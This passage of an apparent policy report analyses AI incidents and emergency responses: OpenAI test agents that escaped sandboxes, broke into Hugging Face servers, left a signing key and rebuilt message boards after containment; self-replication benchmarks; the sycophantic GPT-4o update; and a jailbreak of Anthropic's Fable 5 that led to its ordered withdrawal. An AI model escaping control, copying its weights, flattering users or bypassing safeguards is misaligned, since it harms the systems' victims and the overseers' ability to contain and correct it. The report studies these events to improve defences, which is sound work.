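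OpenAI was much better placed to filter than Hugging Face. All of the agents' traffic had to leave through OpenAI's network, and on 20 July the company denied every research sandbox access to the outside. In the simulations of Code Red, the 40 largest internet providers had to act together. OpenAI could act alone, provided it left no gaps. It had left one before. Its outbound controls blocked an agent on 9 July, but the agent then got out through the software store.

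Seizing a control point worked best. Conficker's opponents had to keep up with 50,000 domain names a day because the worm ran on strangers' computers and only its instructions came from outside. OpenAI, by contrast, controlled the computers that ran the July agents. The agents had placed small control programs on Hugging Face's servers, but these only carried out the agents' instructions and would have received no more once OpenAI ended the runs. OpenAI also disabled 311 folders that the agents had used for messages. That alone would have been a poor defence, because agents had set up a new message board within three days after the store was rebuilt on 6 July.

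Patching can no longer end an outbreak by itself, because a patch protects a machine for good only against a worm that depends on one flaw. In the same episode, OpenAI closed the flaw that the agents had used in June, but the agents found another that the software's maker did not know about. Patching still helps, because each closed flaw slows an agent down and leads to more failed attempts that a monitor can notice.

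Responders needed no warrant to remove the agents from OpenAI's own machines, and they did it quickly. In the first hours of 20 July, they deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and shut down six of the agents' programs. Hugging Face cleaned its own servers, so nobody had to enter someone else's computers, as the FBI did in 2021.

### If an agent could copy itself

No step in OpenAI's account involved an agent copying the model's weights. An agent that did so would no longer depend on its developer, so the developer could not end the outbreak by stopping a run.

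Such an agent would still spread more slowly than a worm, because its weights take much longer to copy. Defenders have to remove the average copy before it makes another. With Slammer, they would have had 12 seconds. With an agent that has a terabyte of weights, they would have at least 13 minutes on a fast commercial line and more than two hours on a line a tenth as fast. They would have proportionally less time with smaller models.

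An agent would also have fewer computers to spread to than a worm. Slammer could use any computer with the right database software, but a large model needs several expensive graphics processors. Most of these are in data centres, whose owners bill their customers and would notice heavy use more readily than Conficker's victims noticed the worm. But a small, unmonitored cluster can run a leaked model, as Barnett points out, so an agent that kept to a handful of machines could be hard to find, though it would be slow to do harm on a large scale.

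The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested how close models are to this. In *RepliBench* (April 2025), Black and colleagues divided self-replication into obtaining money and computing power, copying weights out of a secured system, installing them on new machines, and staying there. They wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved more than half the tasks within ten attempts in 15 of the groups, but in only nine groups on the hardest versions. Models could rent servers and write programs that spread by themselves. They had trouble passing identity checks at banks and cloud companies, and setting up copies that would last. In the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the success rate on its replication tests rose from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025. The institute added that the tests were simplified and that a model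 would be unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

Those tests are older than the models that attacked Hugging Face, and the attack is evidence about some of the obstacles they identified. The July agents used credentials that people had left in public and broke into a machine that someone else was renting from a cloud company, so they did not have to pass an identity check to get a server. The key they left in the software store let other agents back in six days later. The attack took place under real conditions, with companies defending themselves, but it provides no evidence about the hardest step, which is getting a terabyte of closely guarded weights out of a developer's network unnoticed.

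### Response plans for a loss of control

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, says that when a system escapes human control, people should detect the problem, verify it, respond and recover. The response has two steps. Containment stops the system from operating freely by cutting it off from what it needs, such as data centres, networks and electricity. Threat neutralisation then removes the danger before anyone lifts the containment, because otherwise lifting it would bring the danger back.

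OpenAI made that last mistake. It contained the agents on 5 July by taking the software store offline, then resumed the tests two days later with the same kind of agents and the same impossible tasks. The agents escaped again almost at once. Gruetzemacher also warns that a system under containment might leave dormant copies of itself on other devices. The forgotten signing key was a mild version of this, since it let agents on a different model resume what the earlier ones had started.

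The plan treats accidents and adversaries differently. If systems get out of hand through their interactions, as when several trading programs feed on each other's moves, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers that act automatically and are easy to reset. If a system is deliberately working against human control, he recommends a planned series of stronger measures, each of which someone has to authorise. Both come in three classes of severity:

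- Class 0 covers closer monitoring, sandboxes and automatic off switches.
- Class 1 goes as far as shutting down parts of national networks or denying a system computing power.
- Class 2 accepts catastrophic damage, such as turning off a power grid, to prevent something worse.

The July attack doesn't fit neatly into either of Gruetzemacher's categories, though he allows for overlapping cases. Agents that were supposed to work alone began to coordinate, which he lists as an accident. But accidents of that kind should end when someone breaks the connection between the systems, and these agents made new connections. This suggests that a circuit-breaker for agents should stop the agents themselves, since cutting the channel between them delayed them by only about three days.

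He leaves detection and verification out of his plan, arguing that a response should work even when they go badly. Hugging Face stopped the attack without establishing who was behind it, which supports him on verification. The evidence on detection contradicts him, because nearly all the time lost in June and July was spent noticing the problem or judging how serious it was. Once people had decided to act, the response took hours.

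An earlier framework, published in 2025 by Somani and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, comes closer to addressing this weakness. Gruetzemacher says it concentrates on how ready organisations are and how well the many parties coordinate. In early July, the OpenAI leaders responsible for incidents did not know that agents had built a message board, although another team had seen one in May. Better coordination within OpenAI might have prevented the attack, and would have cost far less than any of the Class 1 measures.

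### The incident against the four conditions for lending

The harm spread through exposed credentials, software flaws and messages between agents, not through a shortage of cash, so the first condition for ending an emergency by lending fails. The condition that the borrower's assets cover the loan is irrelevant here. OpenAI could presumably have paid for all of Hugging Face's repairs, but that would not have brought back the stolen code or stopped any of the agents.

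A lender must be able to identify the borrower and bind it to terms. This condition failed for a week and then held in part. Nobody knew whom to contact until 20 July, when OpenAI was identified. OpenAI controlled the agents, and it could promise to change its tests and be held to that promise. If agents were running on copied weights, there might never be a company to contact, or the company that trained the model might no longer control it.

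Speed was the remaining problem, because the agents needed less than 13 hours on a weekend to spread from one server to several groups of servers. The help that would have mattered was a person with the authority to end the test. Hugging Face also had trouble studying the attack, because when it sent the agents' commands to commercial AI models for analysis, the providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and did in hours work that would usually have taken days. A smaller victim might have had neither the hardware nor the staff to do this. Developers could arrange in advance for known security teams to use their strongest models without those filters during an emergency, much as banks leave collateral with a central bank before they need to borrow.

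## CrowdStrike in 2024 and GPT-4o in 2025: rolling back a faulty update

A developer that releases a faulty version of a widely used system usually rolls it back, which means replacing it with an earlier version. How well a rollback works depends largely on where the software runs. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update after 78 minutes, but its customers needed about ten days to get nearly all their computers running again. In April 2025 OpenAI took three days to conclude that an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, was a mistake, and then replaced it for everyone in about a day. Both companies acted without a government order.

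### The fault in CrowdStrike's update

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches a computer for signs of an attack. The company releases new versions of the sensor's code in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sends out small data files that describe suspicious behaviour for the sensor to look for. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows that these files did not go out in stages, and that customers who stayed on an older sensor still received them.

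According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a sensor version released in February 2024 introduced a new type of rule with 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed, because the rules used in testing and the first ones sent to customers had a wildcard in the last field, which accepts anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a specific value in field 21. The program that checks rules before release was written to expect 21 values from the sensor, so it approved the rule. On customers' computers, the sensor tried to read a 21st value, ran past the end of its list and crashed.

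Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that kernel code cannot crash and restart with little harm, as an ordinary program can. When the Falcon sensor crashed, Windows crashed too. Security companies accept this risk because kernel software can see the whole system, start before most malicious programs do, and resist an intruder who tries to switch it off.

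### Why crashed computers stayed down

CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and replaced it at 05:27. Computers that were off or offline between those times were safe. A computer that had already crashed could download the corrected file only if it started Windows and connected to the internet before the sensor crashed it again. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to plug in a network cable before restarting, because a wired connection comes up faster than wifi. If that failed, somebody had to remove the faulty file by hand. On a computer with an encrypted disk, that person might first have to find the recovery key.

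Computers rented in the cloud were easier to repair because nobody had to visit them. An administrator could attach the crashed machine's disk to a working machine, delete the file and put the disk back, or restore the whole machine from a copy saved before 04:09.

CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. By its own count, more than 97 per cent of Windows sensors were online again by 24 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July, which is close to normal because the number varies by about 1 per cent from week to week. Meanwhile, criminals targeted customers looking for instructions. One group circulated a fake recovery manual that installed data-stealing software.

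In *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. The disruption was disproportionately large because so many of those devices belonged to large organisations. In a letter to CrowdStrike's chief executive three days after the outage, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2024) cited more than 3,000 cancelled flights and 11,800 delayed ones in the United States, along with cancelled surgeries and disrupted emergency call centres.

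The amount of manual work explains much of the delay. If each machine took 15 minutes of somebody's time, a figure assumed here for illustration, 8.5 million machines would take about 2.1 million hours. Microsoft (2024) put more than 5,000 support engineers to work around the clock, but if they had done all the repairs themselves, each would have needed about 425 hours, more than ten working weeks. The true total could be lower, since some machines recovered after a restart, or higher, since some technicians had to travel or search for keys. The committee's letter cites press reports of "millions of manual labor hours", which is at least the same order of magnitude.

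Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) is the most widely quoted estimate of the losses. It covers only direct losses at the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. Health care companies lost the most, at $1.94 billion, followed by banks at $1.15 billion, and six airlines together lost about $860 million. Parametrix also found that industries relying on physical computers took longer to recover. The company sells insurance against outages and published its estimate within a week, so the figure is only a rough guide.

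### How GPT-4o became too agreeable

The GPT-4o update made the model sycophantic but did not cause any crashes. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the updated model as endorsing harmful ideas.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how this could lead to flattery. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new reward and other changes together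 weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

Several checks before release could have caught the problem:

- The automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- The safety tests that could block a release concentrated on harm that a malicious user might do.
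- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the trial had gone well.

The trial was the weakest check because its measures included thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn more of those, so a more flattering model was likely to do well.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This reduced the problem without replacing the model. The full rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours. On 29 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that free users had the older version back and that paying users would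 have it later that day (The Decoder, 2025).

### Hosted and installed systems

| | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the software ran | Customers' computers | OpenAI's servers |
| From release to the start of the rollback | 78 minutes | About four days |
| From then until service was nearly normal | About ten days | About one day |
| Who had to do the work | CrowdStrike and its customers' staff | OpenAI |

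A hosted system runs on servers the developer owns or rents, while an installed system runs on the customer's machines. ChatGPT is hosted, and OpenAI's software sends each message to one of many machines running a copy of the model. To roll back an update, engineers load the earlier weights onto some of the machines, check that those machines work, send users' messages to them, and repeat until no machine runs the faulty version. None of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users had to install anything for the GPT-4o rollback. OpenAI says it spread the rollback over a day to keep the service stable.

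A second advantage of hosting is that a faulty chatbot cannot easily interfere with its own replacement. Engineers load the old weights through separate software, which works no matter how badly the model answers. CrowdStrike, by contrast, had to send its correction to the computers its update had just crashed.

Installed software can have a similar safeguard. At the hearing published as *An Outage Strikes* (2025), Representative Eric Swalwell recalled that the security company Symantec had also crashed customers' computers with a faulty update, in 2007. Symantec then built a mechanism that detected errors and automatically restored the computer to a working state. A similar mechanism in Falcon might have avoided much of the manual repair.

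### What makes a rollback possible

A company can only go back to a version it has kept. Storing an old AI model is cheap, but running it takes expensive servers. If a developer has moved all its servers to the new model, it has to reload the old one before it can switch back. CrowdStrike and OpenAI both had a recent version that worked, so neither had to build a replacement during the emergency.

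A staged release limits how many people need the rollback. CrowdStrike adopted one for its data files after the outage. A new file now goes first to a small test group, called a canary. If nothing goes wrong, it goes to larger and larger groups, called rings, and the company waits after each one to check the computers' reports. If the July file had gone first to 1 per cent of the machines it crashed, 85,000 would have needed repair. At 15 minutes each, that is about 21,000 hours of work rather than 2.1 million.

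Staging an update takes time, and security companies have a reason to hurry. An hour's wait in the first ring would be far too long against a worm as fast as Slammer. But CrowdStrike's July file was only meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, so a day's delay would probably have done its customers little harm.

The company also needs a health signal, a measurement that shows when the new version is doing harm. A crashed computer stops reporting, so ten test machines would have been enough to expose CrowdStrike's fault. Rare faults need a much larger group. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 100,000, the chance that this happens at least once in *n* conversations is

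1 − (1 − 1/100,000)*ⁿ*

That chance reaches 95 per cent only after about 300,000 conversations, and somebody still has to recognise the bad answer. If 500 million people each had one conversation a week, the same fault would occur 5,000 times a week.

A larger trial would not have stopped the faulty GPT-4o update, because users in the trial rated it well. OpenAI now says it will hold back a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when the user trial looks good. This means trusting a few testers over the ratings of many users, which is uncomfortable for a company that sells to those users, but the testers were right about the April update.

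Customers must also be able to work with the older version. A hospital's software may stop working after a rollback if it relies on a feature of the new model. A customer can reduce this risk by testing its systems with both versions and deciding when to switch, if the supplier allows it. CrowdStrike now lets customers choose when and where its data files arrive.

### Where a rollback fails

As Meta found with LLaMA, a developer cannot roll back copies it does not control. Users who downloaded a faulty open-weight model keep it until they choose to replace it. Fine-tuned copies, which a customer has trained further on its own data, inherit the fault. Even a customer that wants to cooperate has to repeat its training on the earlier weights and test the result again, which may take weeks.

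A rollback also does not undo what people or machines have already done. CrowdStrike's correction did not restore missed flights or cancelled operations. OpenAI noted that many people now ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, but it did not estimate in its accounts how many acted on bad advice during those days in April. Agents make this worse because they act without waiting for a person to decide. In four days a faulty agent could pay hundreds of invoices, change customer records and send emails. Staff with a complete log of its actions could reverse some of the payments and record changes, but they could not unsend the emails.

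The older version may have the same flaw. CrowdStrike's corrected file removed the rule that triggered the crash, but the miscount remained in every Windows sensor released since February until the company sent out a repair. It planned to make that repair generally available by 9 August, and in the meantime it changed its checking program to allow only wildcards in field 21. The restored version of GPT-4o may well have had a milder form of the fault that led to its rollback, since OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time before the April update and the company described the restored version only as "more balanced". An older version can also bring back security holes that the newer one closed. If every available version has a dangerous flaw, the developer can only repair the system while it runs or switch it off.

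Finally, users may not want to give up a version. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had built their work around the older model and others because they had become attached to its manner. Within days OpenAI made it available again to paying subscribers. The company was moving users to a newer model, but people can depend just as much on a new version that a rollback would remove. OpenAI could quickly restore GPT-4o, and could roll back the April update, because it ran the model on its own servers and still had the weights.

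OpenAI had not removed GPT-4o to stop an emergency, so it lost little by giving in to users' complaints. A developer that withdraws a model because it is dangerous would face similar complaints, and would lose money if subscribers left. It would have to keep the model offline despite the complaints, and it could not treat the model's popularity as evidence that it was safe, a mistake OpenAI had already made with its trial in April.

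### Would a loan have helped?

CrowdStrike had $4.0 billion in cash on 31 July 2024 and could borrow another $750 million under an existing agreement. The harm spread through crashed computers rather than a shortage of cash, so the case did not meet the first condition for ending an emergency by lending. The GPT-4o case did not meet it either, because the harm came from the model's answers.

The second condition, that the borrower's assets cover the loan, would have mattered only if CrowdStrike had needed to borrow to compensate its customers. Covering the Fortune 500 companies' entire $5.4 billion in losses would have required about $650 million more than all its cash and credit. But its standard contracts limit its liability, so it had no automatic duty to pay that much.

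The third condition holds much better here than for a public leak or a runaway agent. Everyone knew on the first day that CrowdStrike was responsible, and CrowdStrike had contracts with its customers. A lender could have identified the company and bound it to terms, but no loan would have fixed the computers.

The comparison with a bank run fails most clearly on speed. A central bank can send money within hours, but CrowdStrike's customers were short of technicians and recovery keys. Compensation can repair an airline's finances months later, but it cannot restart computers, and it may not cover the full loss. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the Fortune 500 losses, leaving the companies to bear the remaining $4.3 billion to $4.9 billion or try to recover it from others. Gorelick (2024) reports that the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and the analytics firm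 CyberCube also estimated that the great majority of the damage was uninsured.

A loan could still have helped a small shop that could not take payments for a week and had wages to pay. A hospital with hundreds of crashed computers would have needed to spend the money before the July outage, on recovery drives, people trained to use them, and a list of recovery keys stored independently of the same software.

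## The ordered withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

CrowdStrike and OpenAI chose to withdraw their faulty updates, but in June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two AI models that the company wanted to keep online. Three days after the release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it cut off everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

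Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Fable 5 was the version for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders.

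### Friday 12 June

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June about a report by its own researchers, who had got around some of Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the researchers worded their requests so that Fable pointed out a number of software vulnerabilities and, once, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

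At least five other companies called officials too. The administration spent hours on Friday morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. Digital Today, summarising a Politico report, says the administration asked the company to do so voluntarily within 24 hours. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe. The written order reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

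The 90 minutes became the best-known detail of the episode. NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* treats them as the time Anthropic had to comply with the written order, but on Axios' timeline the 90 minutes ended at 2.30 p.m., almost three hours before the order arrived. The shutdown was complete about nine hours after the phone call and less than five hours after the order.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes his demand that, "until further notice", Anthropic apply for a licence before giving any foreign national anywhere in the world access to the models. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. They covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online.

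### How dangerous was the bypass?

The government never published its evidence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who gave one version of the government's case. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, Anthropic refused, and the export order was a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause by Anthropic would have prevented the order.

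Officials may have had another reason. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) lists concern about unauthorised Chinese access among the reported causes. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) cautions that this account has a single source and that Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with it. If the account is true, it would explain why Lutnick barred only foreigners, even though a jailbreak works equally well for Americans. It would also explain why he barred them from Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable's safeguards was a weak reason to withdraw it.

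In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. It later reported that in its own tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions that ordinary defenders ask.

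Anthropic accepts that Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard. The dispute is about whether this gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere, and Anthropic has the better evidence. It named the models it tested, and Amazon, which wrote the original report, could contradict its findings if they were wrong. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

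But officials did not have those results on the Friday. They had a day-old warning about a model with unusual hacking skills, from a company that stood to lose money if Anthropic did badly, and a developer asking them to trust its judgement of its own product. The blogger thezvi concludes in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there was no real jailbreak, but that Anthropic should have taken Fable down anyway. He thinks the White House needs the power to demand this and should get some deference when it claims an emergency. A voluntary pause would have let CAISI repeat Amazon's tests, and users would have lost access for two or three days instead of 18.

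Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It had a particular reason to want protection from arbitrary decisions, because it was already fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. No published evidence shows that this quarrel influenced Lutnick, but he gave outsiders no criteria for judging whether it had.

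### A return in two stages

On 26 June Lutnick removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He cited "significant progress" and said appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government knew who would use it.

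Fable 5's return had to wait for a technical fix. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and Fable passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also interrupts harmless requests more often during routine programming. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

A 99 per cent block rate can still let a persistent attacker through. If every attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, someone who tried 100 times would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic monitors Fable for successful attacks. Anthropic also says that any answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. If that is true, the monitoring and the lack of detail protect the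 public more than the block rate does, and a regulator deciding whether to let a model return should check them as well.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing and a significant amount of computing power. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable. It is unclear from this whether the classifier, the promises or CAISI's tests had satisfied him. On 18 June, four members of the House had asked him what criteria would end the order and who would decide. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they offered a classified meeting if necessary, so secrecy alone did not justify leaving Congress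 without an answer.

### What the outage cost users

There seems to be no published estimate of the total loss. The most detailed claim comes from Legion, a US company that makes tools for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada. Legion sued the government on 23 June, and its complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). This is hard to believe, since Legion had used Fable for three days at most and could still use Opus 4.8. Legion dropped the suit after the order ended (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), so no court tested the claim.

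Indian developers and companies had only just begun to experiment with the models, according to Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*. Ashish Tandon, chief executive of Indusface, told the paper that the shutdown had broken the assumption that the best technology stays available to anyone who pays for a licence. Chandrakant Agrawal, an executive at AppSquadz, warned in NDTV's article that a company that loses a model can lose an entire business process. Both were describing a risk more than a loss, since the outage did limited damage, partly because Fable was so new. The same order against a model that companies had relied on for a year would have done far more damage.

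Cyber defenders may have lost more. Axios reports that the withdrawal weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies. The approved US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks, but on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad. The order therefore also delayed some of the patching that protects people against models like Mythos 5.

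Customers had little prospect of compensation. Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend a service that becomes illegal and exclude any liability for the consequences, according to an article for British businesses on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary. A government that wants the power to switch off a widely used model could set up a fund for such losses. Money would have had few other uses in this episode, because the shortage was of access to a model.

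### An export rule used as an off switch

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that such a letter lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for something it used to do without one. The department does not have to consult the public first, so it can act in a day. It had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

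It is unclear whether the Commerce Department had the authority to apply export controls here. Fable's weights never left Anthropic's servers, and users abroad only sent questions and received answers. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a Mondaq article by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the department said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it. Lutnick also relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as Russia and China, to bar foreigners of every nationality.

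The government could reply that answers can give away the model itself. In distillation, a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because of how export law treats finished software. Showing a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that customers run doesn't count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic. He thinks the department could arguably control dangerous answers as technical information, but it would then have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop them.

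Even if the order was lawful, it was badly suited to stopping a dangerous product. Export law controls who receives something, so if Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, it could have kept Fable running for all Americans, including criminals, without fixing the bypass. The order stopped the model completely only because Anthropic could not make that check. A similar order could be much less effective against a developer that collected passport details.

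The withdrawal went well technically because Anthropic ran the models on servers it could control and had older models ready. The third condition for lending, that the lender can identify the borrower and bind it to terms, was only partly met. The government could identify Anthropic and threaten it with penalties, but Anthropic could not identify the foreign users whom the order was meant to exclude. About a day passed between Amazon's warning and the shutdown, and most of that time was spent on argument. By comparison, OpenAI had needed three days just to conclude that its GPT-4o update was a mistake.

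The models' return to service was the weak part, and other laws would not have worked much better. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe and Asia. He found that only seven had binding requirements for stopping a system, and none fully explained when operation may resume.

### What the AI Act and car recalls do differently

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, withdrawal means keeping an AI system from reaching the market, while recall means getting it back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. A developer that hosts its model does both by switching off access. If it has released the model's weights, it can still withdraw the file but cannot recall the copies others have downloaded.

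Article 93 of the Act covers general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. The European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. It may ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can demand that a provider reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The test for a recall is surprisingly loose for the most drastic step, since the article requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate".

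The procedure is much stricter than the one in Washington. The Commission must state its exact grounds, and the provider normally gets at least ten working days to reply. In an urgent case the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. It can also discuss the risk with the provider beforehand, make the provider's promises legally binding and close the case. But Article 93 contains no test for returning a recalled model to service. According to the British article on Mondaq, the Act's powers to order a withdrawal also may not work well when a company hosts its AI outside the EU.

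US car recalls have a clearer trigger and a longer record. When a vehicle has a safety defect or breaks a federal safety standard, the manufacturer must report the problem to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days. It must then notify owners and either repair or replace the car for free or refund the price. If the manufacturer will not act, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall, but it must first show the company its evidence and hear the company's reply.

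| | June 2026 order | AI Act, Article 93 | US car recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No published test | "Necessary and appropriate" | A safety defect or a breach of a federal standard |
| Company's chance to reply | Phone calls on the day | At least ten working days, or afterwards if urgent | Before NHTSA's final order |
| Remedy | Apply for a licence | Reduce the risk, restrict, withdraw or recall | Free repair, replacement or refund |
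| How it ends | The Commerce Secretary decides | Binding promises can close a case | Each owner gets the remedy, and the company reports progress |

By most estimates, garages repair only two-thirds to three-quarters of recalled cars, because many owners never bring them in. Anthropic completed its withdrawal in one evening, so a regulator of hosted models can worry less about whether a recall reaches every user and more about whether the repair works.

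Software in cars already raises the same problem. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add safeguards to Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and sent the update over the internet. Four months later NHTSA began investigating whether the update was adequate, because cars that had received it were still crashing. No comparable public check followed Fable's return.

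### Writing a recall order for an AI model

Lutnick identified the models by product name, which is too vague. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same weights and different safeguards, and the Fable 5 that returned on 1 July had the same name as the one he had banned. An order should specify the version of the safeguards and identify the weights by a digital fingerprint of the file. It must also reach the cloud companies that resell access. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to look for aliases and automatic routing, because software can send requests to a model without a company's staff knowing.

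A withdrawal order needs separate instructions for customised copies, which probably have the same flaw as the original but a different name. The developer can disable a copy that runs on its own servers. If the customer runs it, the order has to bind the customer, and somebody needs a list of the customers who have copies. Carmakers can find owners through state registration records, but there is no public register of who holds copies of an AI model.

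The order should also name a fallback, and someone has to test the fallback for the same flaw. Opus 4.8 was the obvious replacement for Fable, but in Anthropic's own tests it found the same vulnerabilities. If finding them had been the danger, moving users to Opus 4.8 would not have removed it. Some users also need an exemption from the start. The government restored access for trusted defenders after two weeks, but it could have kept them connected throughout if it had prepared a list in advance.

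The hardest part is saying in advance what evidence would end the order. Anthropic is drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much capability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the technique helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might score high on the others, because ordinary-sounding questions were enough and news reports had described the idea. Adding up the four scores could therefore make a harmless bypass look moderately serious. A better rule would count the other scores only if the capability gain reached a set minimum. Someone other than the developer should do the scoring, because developers have an interest in low scores.

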